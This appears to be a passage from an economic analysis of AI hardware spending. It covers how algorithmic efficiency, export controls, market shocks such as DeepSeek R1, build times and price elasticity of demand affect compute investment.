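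The figures for the larger model also conflict with the study's own definition. Both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model within the same number of steps, so they should have scored at least one. Correcting the scores would strengthen the case that these methods benefit from scale. But the experiment didn't include the two advances that gave the largest gains in the team's survey, mixture-of-experts models and the switch from older designs to the transformer.

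The main objection is that researchers can discover a method in small experiments and predict how it will perform in large ones. For example, by Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the larger transformer in the original 2017 paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, about 20 million times less than Grok 4. OpenAI has reported predicting some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. If a method's benefits grow predictably with scale, researchers can recognise them without a huge training run.

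The researcher Tom Davidson has raised a version of this objection. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though laboratories can run relatively few experiments at the largest scale. Henry Josephson, who presented the Chicago team's work for Epoch AI, replies that "small" experiments have become much larger. An experiment on a few hundred advanced chips is small for a leading laboratory, but it uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. Josephson thinks experiments of this size may be enough to find methods that work at the frontier.

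The work of Gundlach and colleagues supports both sides. Their final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips and showed that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they already knew which designs to compare. Small experiments can also mislead. OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong, which later researchers traced partly to the small models OpenAI had used, and DeepMind published a correction about two years later. Large experiments probably help researchers find and confirm good methods, but the evidence doesn't show that those experiments must be close to the size of a frontier training run.

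### Compute and researchers at four laboratories

A laboratory with less compute might make up for it by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well this works from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model is

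ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The coefficient σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If σ is above one, they are good substitutes, and if it is below one, a shortage of either holds back research.

They estimate σ at 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace compute quite easily. But a given amount of compute may be less useful when frontier models are larger, so their second model counts the near-frontier-scale experiments a laboratory could run. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all. The results differ because a FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, while a frontier-scale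 experiment became more expensive.

The data can't show which model is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's other research and development used about nine times as much compute, by cost, as its final training runs. An error of this size wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. This uncertainty is especially serious for the second model, because a constant ratio means every laboratory could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

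The second model explains 98 per cent of the variation, but this overstates the support for it. The model assumes that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation. In the first model, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which makes compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. With only 27 observations, these estimates are compatible with very different effects of a compute shortage.

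AI agents could change the balance, because laboratories may be able to add AI researchers much faster than human ones. But these agents need compute too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper also describes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. This was a single run on one task, so it is only an early sign that AI labour can't yet replace human researchers freely.

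### How much compute goes to research

Laboratories' spending suggests that experiments are important to them. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, even when inference is counted in the total. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied.

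Compute spending outside final training runs includes synthetic data, unreleased models and tests of new algorithms, so it is an upper limit on what the companies spent looking for better methods. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research and development compute costs from stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of final runs from the FLOP used to train each published model, assuming rental prices of about $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be far off for final runs to be the main expense.

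These budgets can also help estimate how much research depends on compute. If a company spends its research money as efficiently as possible, cutting an input by one per cent reduces research effort by one per cent multiplied by that input's share of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If experimental compute makes up the other two thirds, a one per cent cut in it reduces research effort by about 0.67 per cent. This method works only for small cuts, and it depends on companies' beliefs about the value of experiments, which could be wrong.

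### Export controls as a natural experiment

US export controls come closer to a real test of what happens when hardware is scarce. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If scarcity pushes researchers towards efficient methods, Chinese laboratories should have become unusually efficient.

DeepSeek is the best-known example. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, according to Sanderson and colleagues. DeepSeek also used H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 sold in China that has slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's main problem was export bans on advanced chips rather than money, so its engineers had a strong reason to save compute.

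However, DeepSeek might have done much of this without export controls. One of V3's most important features was its mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had applied to language models in 2017, when they had plenty of hardware. American companies also want to save compute, since cheaper training lets them build better models on the same budget. Llama 3.1 is easy to beat in this comparison because it didn't use a mixture-of-experts design, and the most efficient American laboratories publish too little for anyone to compare them with DeepSeek. The chip-hours for V3 also cover only its training, not the experiments that led to its design.

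Chinese laboratories could also save compute by learning from foreign models. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to distil them, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese company. When another company has paid for part of the compute, a laboratory's low training costs are weak evidence that scarcity made its researchers more inventive.

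If Chinese companies mostly copied, they would probably spend less on experiments and a larger share of their research budget on final runs. Denain and Wu find some sign of this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, whose share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share depends on one video model, which accounted for about 40 per cent of its final training compute. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5. Even if they copied, both companies evidently still ran many experiments of their own.

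It's also unclear how scarce hardware was. The controls limited DeepSeek's access to Nvidia chips, but it still trained on them. Chinese companies could also use chips bought before the rules tightened, rent capacity abroad or buy from smugglers. Researchers can't calculate how strongly each company responded to the restrictions unless they know how much compute it had and how much it would have had otherwise.

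The experience of Chinese laboratories is still evidence that progress doesn't stop when a laboratory can't get the best hardware. It is weaker evidence that scarcity leads researchers to methods suited to small scale. As Josephson points out in his piece for Epoch AI, DeepSeek's most important methods work best in large models. The company still needed thousands of chips, and it made better use of them.

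### What a spending cut would do to algorithms

The effect of a spending cut depends first on how algorithms (A) and compute (T) combine. If capability is A × T, researchers can keep improving models with whatever hardware they have, and a cut slows algorithmic progress only by reducing experiments. If capability is closer to min(A, T) × T, new algorithms may bring little benefit until spending recovers. If researchers adapt their methods to the compute they expect to have, a cut would do the most damage in the first few years, before they find methods suited to less hardware.

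Freezing spending would slow progress less than cutting it, because chips still get about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, so a company with a flat budget could keep adding compute. Under the second formula, effective compute could then grow by a factor of up to 1.7 a year, compared with 16 when compute grows fourfold. Growth in effective compute doesn't translate directly into usefulness.

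A cut in experimental compute could also slow the discovery of new algorithms. Suppose a laboratory spends two thirds of its research budget on experimental compute and the rest on staff, then halves that compute. With Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ, research effort falls by about 35 per cent, and the laboratory would need about 2.4 times as many researchers to offset the loss. If σ is zero, research effort falls by half, and hiring more researchers can't offset any of the loss.

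The second model counts experiments relative to the size of frontier models, so a laboratory that halves both its experimental compute and its largest training run can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Research would continue at the same pace, though on smaller models. It would slow much more if the laboratory kept its final runs at full size and took the whole cut out of experiments.

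A large cut would probably fall mostly on experiments, because final training runs are too small a part of the budget. Cancelling every final run in 2024 would have saved OpenAI only about a tenth of its research and development compute costs. Research is also an obvious target when money is short. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI.

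If only one laboratory cut its spending, it could partly rely on its rivals' discoveries. Epoch AI doubts that this could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because the laboratory would still have to work out which methods matter and then spend months training a new model. If the whole industry cut spending at once, there would also be fewer discoveries to use.

This dependence on hardware would weaken the first branch of Epoch AI's footnote. If faster algorithmic progress brought developers to a capability plateau and they cut their research budgets in response, algorithms would then improve more slowly. The amount of hardware needed to train a model at the plateau would fall more slowly than in the earlier example, where algorithms kept improving at the same rate after spending peaked. If no plateau were near, the same dependence would strengthen the second branch, because higher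 spending would pay for experiments that made the next hardware purchase more valuable.

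## How spending responded to efficiency shocks and fears of a plateau

Several times since late 2024, AI news has given investors a reason to expect lower hardware spending, either because a cheaper method appeared or because a model seemed to improve too little. These episodes show how investors and companies reacted when they suddenly had to consider one of the two possibilities in Epoch AI's footnote, although each episode coincided with other events.

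### DeepSeek's cheap models

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, according to Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek charged about a 27th as much per token as OpenAI charged for o1-preview.

The number that drew the most attention was V3's training cost of $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and notes that the result excludes earlier research and experiments. Because the figure is based on an assumed rent, it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on its cluster of 2,048 chips. R1's reinforcement-learning stage cost about $294,000 more in compute, according to a later account that Taboga cites.

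Comparisons in dollars made V3 look more efficient than it was. Stanford's AI Index put the compute cost of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million, 30 times the figure for V3. In chip-hours, the gap was only a factor of 11. The rest of the gap comes from the price per chip-hour, which works out at about $5.50 in the Llama estimate. Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, considered V3's gain over earlier models impressive but not very unusual by the standards of algorithmic progress. Some people also doubted DeepSeek's account of its hardware. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had secretly acquired 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*).

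On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. An index of semiconductor shares fell by 9.1 per cent, while Meta's shares rose by 1.9 per cent and Amazon's hardly moved. This is roughly what one would expect if investors thought AI companies would need fewer chips, which is bad for chip sellers but may help their customers.

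However, the V3 cost figure had been public for a month by then, and R1 had been out for a week. Taboga notes that prices moved only after data on R1's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. Many investors were probably reacting as much to other people's interpretation of DeepSeek as to new facts about its costs. It was also earnings season, and OpenAI's partners had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project whose investors included Oracle.

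In a preliminary draft, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) tries to separate DeepSeek's effect from general market movements. Zhao measured American companies' exposure to generative AI by how often they mentioned it in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024, then compared their share returns from 21 to 28 January, adjusted for common market factors. Companies with high exposure gained about 1.2 per cent relative to those with low exposure. Zhao analysed AI providers and their hardware suppliers separately and found an abnormal return of −4.6 per cent. Zhao estimates that the 733 high-exposure companies gained about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost.

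Zhao's results suggest that investors expected cheap models to help the companies that use AI, which is a necessary step in the argument that efficiency raises demand. They don't show that investors expected greater use of AI to sustain hardware spending, and the fall in suppliers' share prices suggests they didn't. Zhao also asked listed Chinese companies about their plans on two platforms where investors can question them. Of the 925 that replied, 23.2 per cent had deployed DeepSeek and 31.6 per cent planned to. Companies with something to announce may have been more likely to answer.

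Microsoft's Satya Nadella made his Jevons argument on the day of the fall. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, argued similarly and wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong". Both had reasons to hope they were right, since Microsoft sells cloud computing and Gelsinger had spent most of his career selling chips.

Two days later, Microsoft and Meta kept to their spending plans. Microsoft had set aside $80 billion for AI in its financial year to June 2025, and Meta had promised as much as $65 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025). Neither company could have redone a plan of that size in two days, so this is weak evidence about DeepSeek's effect. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected quarterly capital spending to stay around $22.6 billion until the summer and then to grow more slowly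 in the next financial year. The slower growth could reflect DeepSeek's effect, but she didn't attribute it to cheaper models.

Spending soon rose well above that level. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 30 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). It must have spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then, which is over 50 per cent more than the level Hood had described in January. In January 2026, Meta planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion that year, around twice its pledge at the time of the DeepSeek shock. Fitzgerald's growth figures imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of about $62 billion a quarter in 2024.

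Nvidia recovered too. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Its shares were up 58 per cent a year after the fall, according to The Washington Post's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. The article also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the reaction a "massive overreaction".

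Nvidia's revenue grew after DeepSeek released V3, which is strong evidence against the simplest prediction of January 2025, that companies would respond by buying fewer chips. If DeepSeek's methods reduced demand at all, something else outweighed the effect. Taboga describes the growth as the Jevons paradox in practice, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because nobody knows how much Nvidia would have sold if DeepSeek had never released its models.

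One candidate is that R1 was a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they give better answers when they have more compute to run on. DeepSeek made this type of model cheap and released its weights, which helped spread a way of using AI that needs far more tokens per answer. Kahn pointed this out on the day of the fall. The release therefore combined an efficiency gain with a new reason to use compute, so we can't infer from later spending what the efficiency gain would have done alone.

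### Efficiency news in 2026

On 24 March 2026, Google Research published TurboQuant, a method for compressing the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. The cache takes up scarce memory while a model is running. According to Quartz, the researchers reported that TurboQuant made the cache at least six times smaller without reducing the model's accuracy on tasks such as writing code and summarising text. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, called it "Google's DeepSeek".

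Shares in memory-chip makers fell within days. In South Korea, Samsung fell by nearly 5 per cent and SK Hynix by 6 per cent. In one US trading session, Micron lost 7 per cent and SanDisk 11 per cent, according to Financial News (2026).

TurboQuant's direct effect on memory demand was bound to be much smaller than a sixfold reduction, because the method compresses only the cache and leaves the model's parameters the same size. If the cache takes up 40 per cent of a server's memory, for example, compressing it sixfold frees a third of the total. The method also doesn't help with training, and it was still a laboratory method that no company had deployed widely.

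Other events probably contributed to the fall. In the same U.S. trading session, Intel lost 6.5 per cent and the chip manufacturer TSMC lost 6.2 per cent, although neither depends mainly on selling memory. *LLM Quantization Breakthrough* (2026), a post on a forum for investment professionals, lists movements in the dollar and disruptions to trade as other causes. Memory shares had also risen so far that some investors may have been taking profits. Samsung's shares had nearly tripled in a year, and Micron's and SK Hynix's had more than quadrupled, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*.

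By 27 March, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had steadied while those of flash memory makers kept falling, according to Wallstreetcn's *After two consecutive days of sharp declines* (2026). Between January and July, the large cloud companies raised their spending plans for 2026, so TurboQuant evidently didn't lead them to cut back. But they weren't yet using the method, so they had little reason to change their plans, and Google published it less than a year ago.

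Like R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was an open model from a Chinese company that came close to the best American models, but it wasn't especially cheap. Running a standard set of evaluations on it cost 29 per cent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5. Taboga compares how share prices moved around the R1 and K3 releases.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
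|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The wider market fell by the same amount both times, but Nvidia fell much less in 2026, and the heaviest losses were among Moonshot's Chinese rivals. Taboga interprets R1 as news about how much compute AI needs, and Kimi K3 as news about how many companies could supply a good model. The figures are raw price changes, and Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused them. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Those events should have made chip shares fall further, so they don't explain Nvidia's smaller fall. Investors may also have learned from 2025 that selling Nvidia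 because of a Chinese model could lose them money.

Within days of the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them. At least for Moonshot, demand for the new model made a hardware shortage worse.

### What share prices measure

A fall in a chip company's share price does not necessarily mean that investors expect lower demand for hardware. Share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall while demand rises. For example, a company that sells 50 per cent more chips but earns half as much on each makes 25 per cent less profit. Kahn notes that Nvidia had a smaller advantage in inference than in training, because rivals such as AMD and Groq claimed that their chips could run finished models faster or with less power. If cheap models shifted demand towards inference, total purchases of AI chips could rise while Nvidia faced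 more competition.

Nvidia's share price can fall sharply even if investors still think that AI spending will probably keep growing. Suppose that the company would be worth $3.5 trillion if spending kept growing and $1.4 trillion if it stalled. If investors raised their estimate of the chance of a stall from 10 to 37 per cent, its value would fall by about 17 per cent. The later recovery therefore shows that the outcome investors feared in January 2025 hadn't happened a year later, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong to worry.

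Companies that buy hardware can also lose market value because they spend so much. In October 2026, Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had doubled in a year, yet its shares fell by about 11 per cent in after-hours trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Capital expenditure had pushed its free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and investment) to −$9.1 billion for the quarter. Profits had also missed forecasts, partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on investments in other companies, so spending may account for only part of the fall. Alphabet's share price was therefore a misleading measure of demand for AI hardware, since it fell while demand was rising.

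New AI models usually seem to be good news for companies connected to AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares with high AI exposure outperformed those with low exposure around 29 releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. This held even with R1 in the sample, so R1's effect on chip shares looks like an exception to the usual response to a better model.

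### Fears that larger models had stopped paying off

In November 2024, two months before the DeepSeek shock, several news outlets reported that AI developers were gaining less than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs. The Information reported that Orion, the OpenAI model later released as GPT-4.5, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

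These reports are directly relevant to the first branch of the footnote, since a real capability plateau would remove the main reason to build larger training clusters. Yet they did not cause a fall in chip shares like the one that followed R1. Within three months, Microsoft and Meta had the spending plans they later defended after the DeepSeek shock. Much of that money was for serving customers as well as training models, and Nadella said a capacity shortage was already limiting Microsoft's AI business.

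Developers had also found another use for compute. An early version of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, showed that a model could do better if it spent longer on each question. A plateau in pre-training is much narrower than a capability plateau, because developers can move their compute to a stage where it still helps. Many of the people who reported weaker gains from pre-training made this point, so their reports gave companies a reason to use their chips differently but only a weak reason to buy fewer.

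GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was slow and expensive, and many reviewers found the improvement hard to notice. OpenAI stopped offering it to outside developers that July. But the disappointing model didn't leave OpenAI with spare chips. Sam Altman said at the launch that the company had run out of GPUs, and it first released the model only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The shortage probably had more to do with the general growth of ChatGPT than with demand for GPT-4.5.

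GPT-5 also had a mixed reception when it launched in August 2025. Some users preferred the model it replaced, and OpenAI brought that model back for paying customers within days. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its performance couldn't establish what a larger run would have achieved, though critics took the launch as a sign that scaling had stopped working. In September, Epoch AI (2025) described both GPT-4 and GPT-5 as major leaps on benchmarks over the previous generation. Users had seen several intermediate models since GPT-4, which probably made GPT-5 feel like a smaller step than it was.

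OpenAI's main training run probably shrank during this period, but its total use of compute grew throughout. In an essay on how long computing projects take, Epoch AI estimates that the company's annual compute spending more than doubled, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. By September, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 to exceed $15 billion. Some of the increase went to experiments and to serving hundreds of millions of users.

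These episodes show how companies behave when many outsiders believe a plateau has arrived, but not what they would do at a real one, because capabilities kept improving. Developers have their own test results and may have known that the reports were too pessimistic. If those results had been as bad as the headlines suggested, developers might have acted differently.

### The safety pauses of 2026

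In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training over safety concerns. A pause resembles a plateau in that the developer temporarily can't turn more compute into a more capable model. If hardware purchases depended closely on the pace of development, spending might have fallen.

Spending didn't fall in the available figures. Fitzgerald reports that the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was 22 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their plans for the full year hardly changed between July and October. Microsoft made the one notable cut, which it attributed to late deliveries.

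This is a very weak test. Fitzgerald's count doesn't include the two developers that paused, only companies that rent a great deal of hardware to them. The pauses covered only part of the developers' work, and chips that aren't training a model can serve customers or run other experiments. A developer that expects to resume training will also want to keep its place in the queue for new hardware. Only a long pause, or one that investors expected to be permanent, would show much about whether slower development reduces spending.

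### Orders, building times and unfinished clusters

Companies also can't change their hardware spending quickly. Epoch AI estimates how long it takes to add compute at different scales, starting from the decision to go ahead.

| Investment | What it requires | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
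| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A company that wanted more hardware because of DeepSeek could have rented some the same week. Chips it ordered might have arrived in the summer of 2025, and a new data centre would have opened in 2026 or 2027. Most of the data centres finished in 2025 had been ordered before anyone outside the field had heard of DeepSeek, so the rise in spending that year is poor evidence that R1 increased demand. Spending in 2026 and 2027 could reflect R1's effect better, but by then companies had many newer reasons to change their plans.

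Companies can cut spending faster than they can increase it. A company with a half-finished data centre will probably complete the building, but it can put off filling it with servers, which make up most of the cost. Chips take only about six months to arrive, so a company that had decided in February 2025 that it needed far fewer of them could have reduced its purchases before the end of the year, unless its contracts prevented it. The absence of any visible cut in 2025 is therefore more informative than the increase, and suggests that the largest buyers didn't think cheaper methods had made much of their planned hardware unnecessary.

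Long building times also make it harder to respond to a real plateau. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If a developer growing at that rate has to order hardware two years ahead, it must already have committed to almost five times its current stock. If capability stopped improving tomorrow, the hardware would keep arriving, and spending could remain high for a year or more.

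Epoch AI thinks investors will limit this risk by expanding in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and checking that each step earns money before paying for the next. Investors and chip manufacturers were incredulous when Altman tried to raise as much as $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Epoch AI's own *GATE* model implies that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal, but the essay calls this result dubious. Expanding in steps also means that hardware budgets respond slowly to good news about algorithms, because investors wait to see what the improved models earn.

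Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to building times, so it predicted in 2025 that growth in developers' compute would soon slow. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, and longer building times would delay this to about 2035. The one-year estimate is rough. Near its end, the essay gives the figure as eight months instead, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years.

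OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed yet, since its commitments for 2026 imply a faster increase than in 2025. Renting computing capacity makes such a fast increase easier, because cloud companies had started building some of that capacity years earlier.

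## Prices, demand and the money that pays for hardware

Developers pay for hardware out of sales, or with money from investors who expect sales later. As AI gets cheaper, they can sustain that spending only if customers respond by using much more AI, or if better models lead customers to pay for things they didn't buy before. Data on prices, usage and revenue give some idea of which of these has happened.

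### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Estimates of the fall in AI prices range from 7 per cent a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things. For six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rates for other scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were recent, so they may not last. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead measured the cost of running a benchmark and found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

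*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated prices across the whole market instead of tracking the cheapest models. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and estimated that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Individual models got only about 7 per cent cheaper each year. The rest of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

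These measures all concern tokens or benchmarks, but customers want finished tasks. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI, measured by the cost of completing tasks, was falling 13-fold a year.

| What the estimate follows | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model with a given score, per token | 9- to 900-fold | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
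| Cheapest way to complete a task | 13-fold | Epoch AI |
| Whole market, per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | Zhu |
| List prices of the same models | 1.07-fold | Zhu |

The lowest price can fall much faster than the average. Suppose ten equally good models cost $10 per million tokens and an eleventh enters at $1. The lowest price falls by 90 per cent, but the average falls by only 8 per cent. It may be that few customers switch to the cheapest model, so the lowest price is a better guide to what has become technically possible than to what people pay.

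The price of a task also depends on how many tokens it takes. If a reasoning model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many, the task costs 50 per cent more. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per task. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's figure, because Zhu had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

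The effect of lower prices on hardware demand also depends on why they fell. If a seller cuts its profit margin, each answer still takes the same compute, so any extra use requires more hardware. If better algorithms cut the compute per answer, hardware use rises only if usage grows by a larger factor than compute per answer falls. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the trend changed in May 2024. Du interprets the change as a shift from technology-driven to competition-driven price falls. But the statistical test dates the change without identifying its cause, and better algorithms and fiercer competition arrived together.

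Slower AI development would probably slow the fall in prices, at least by Zhu's measure, since nearly all of that fall came with new models. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Most of these were small, cheap models, so developers might still release more like them even if they paused training of the largest ones.

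Prices can also fall without new models. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Some of the drop came from price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80 per cent cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rest came from customers switching to cheaper models.

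### How demand responds to price

A price cut raises total spending only if the elasticity of demand is above one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated this elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from many companies. Their results don't support the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it, at least in the short run. Microsoft's chief executive had cited the paradox earlier that year, and two of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

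The effect of price on usage is hard to measure because better models both cost more and attract more users. When Demirer and colleagues compared all the models in their sample on the same day, they got an elasticity of 0.55, which understates how strongly buyers respond to price. When they compared companies hosting the same open model at different prices, they got 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. It is based on 32,539 daily observations, but the 95 per cent interval is still wide, from about 0.7 to 1.5.

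Even an elasticity of 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole, because it includes customers who switch from one host to another. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens at $1 per million. One cuts its price to 90 cents, and its sales rise to 112 million tokens while its rival's fall to 90 million. The first host earns slightly more, so its own elasticity is above one. But total sales have risen only from 200 to 202 million tokens, and total spending has fallen from $200 to about $191. OpenRouter's software can also send requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which raises those hosts' sales without any customer deciding to use more AI.

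Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect has limited scope in the short run, but they don't rule one out over several years. A company that sees prices fall this week won't redesign its customer service by next week, but it might do so within two years if prices stay low. The estimate also leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT because their prices vary too little between hosts.

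New models can also seem to expand the market more than they do. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, so counting only the new model's tokens would have greatly overstated growth. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model released the same month, took few customers from the other leading models on OpenRouter, so it may have attracted new use. But some of its users could have come from outside OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 per cent of the inference market according to Nagle and Yue (2025). A customer who switched from buying directly from Google would add to use on OpenRouter but not to the market as a whole.

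Growth in tokens isn't the same as growth in spending, either. On another platform, run by the cloud company Vercel, the number of OpenAI tokens nearly doubled between June and July 2026. At published prices, their value grew by only about 15 per cent, as Peterson (2026) notes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

### New capability and lower prices

People may use more AI because it costs less or because it can do more. In Hao and Merrill's model, the price customers will pay for an extra token is

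p = ωf(q) − δt

Here t is the number of tokens sold, q is the model's quality, f describes how quality affects demand, and ω and δ are constants. A price cut moves customers along the demand curve, while a better model raises the whole curve.

Confusing the effect of lower prices with the effect of better models can make demand look far too elastic. For example, if the price halves and usage quadruples, the elasticity appears to be 2. But if the better model would have tripled usage at the old price, the price cut raised usage by only a further third, and the true elasticity is about 0.4.

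The same problem affects any estimate based on the industry's growth. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025. Fourfold growth in spending implies an elasticity of about 1.5 with Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in prices, and 3.7 with Zhu's 40 per cent fall. Neither number is a real elasticity, because this calculation gives a result above one whenever spending rises while prices fall, whatever caused the rise.

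In early 2026, new capability seems to have mattered more than lower prices. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. Yet Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July, and the price that Ramp's customers paid per token peaked in March. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, link the acceleration to coding agents, which they think became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Customers seem to have spent more because the agents could do work that earlier models couldn't.

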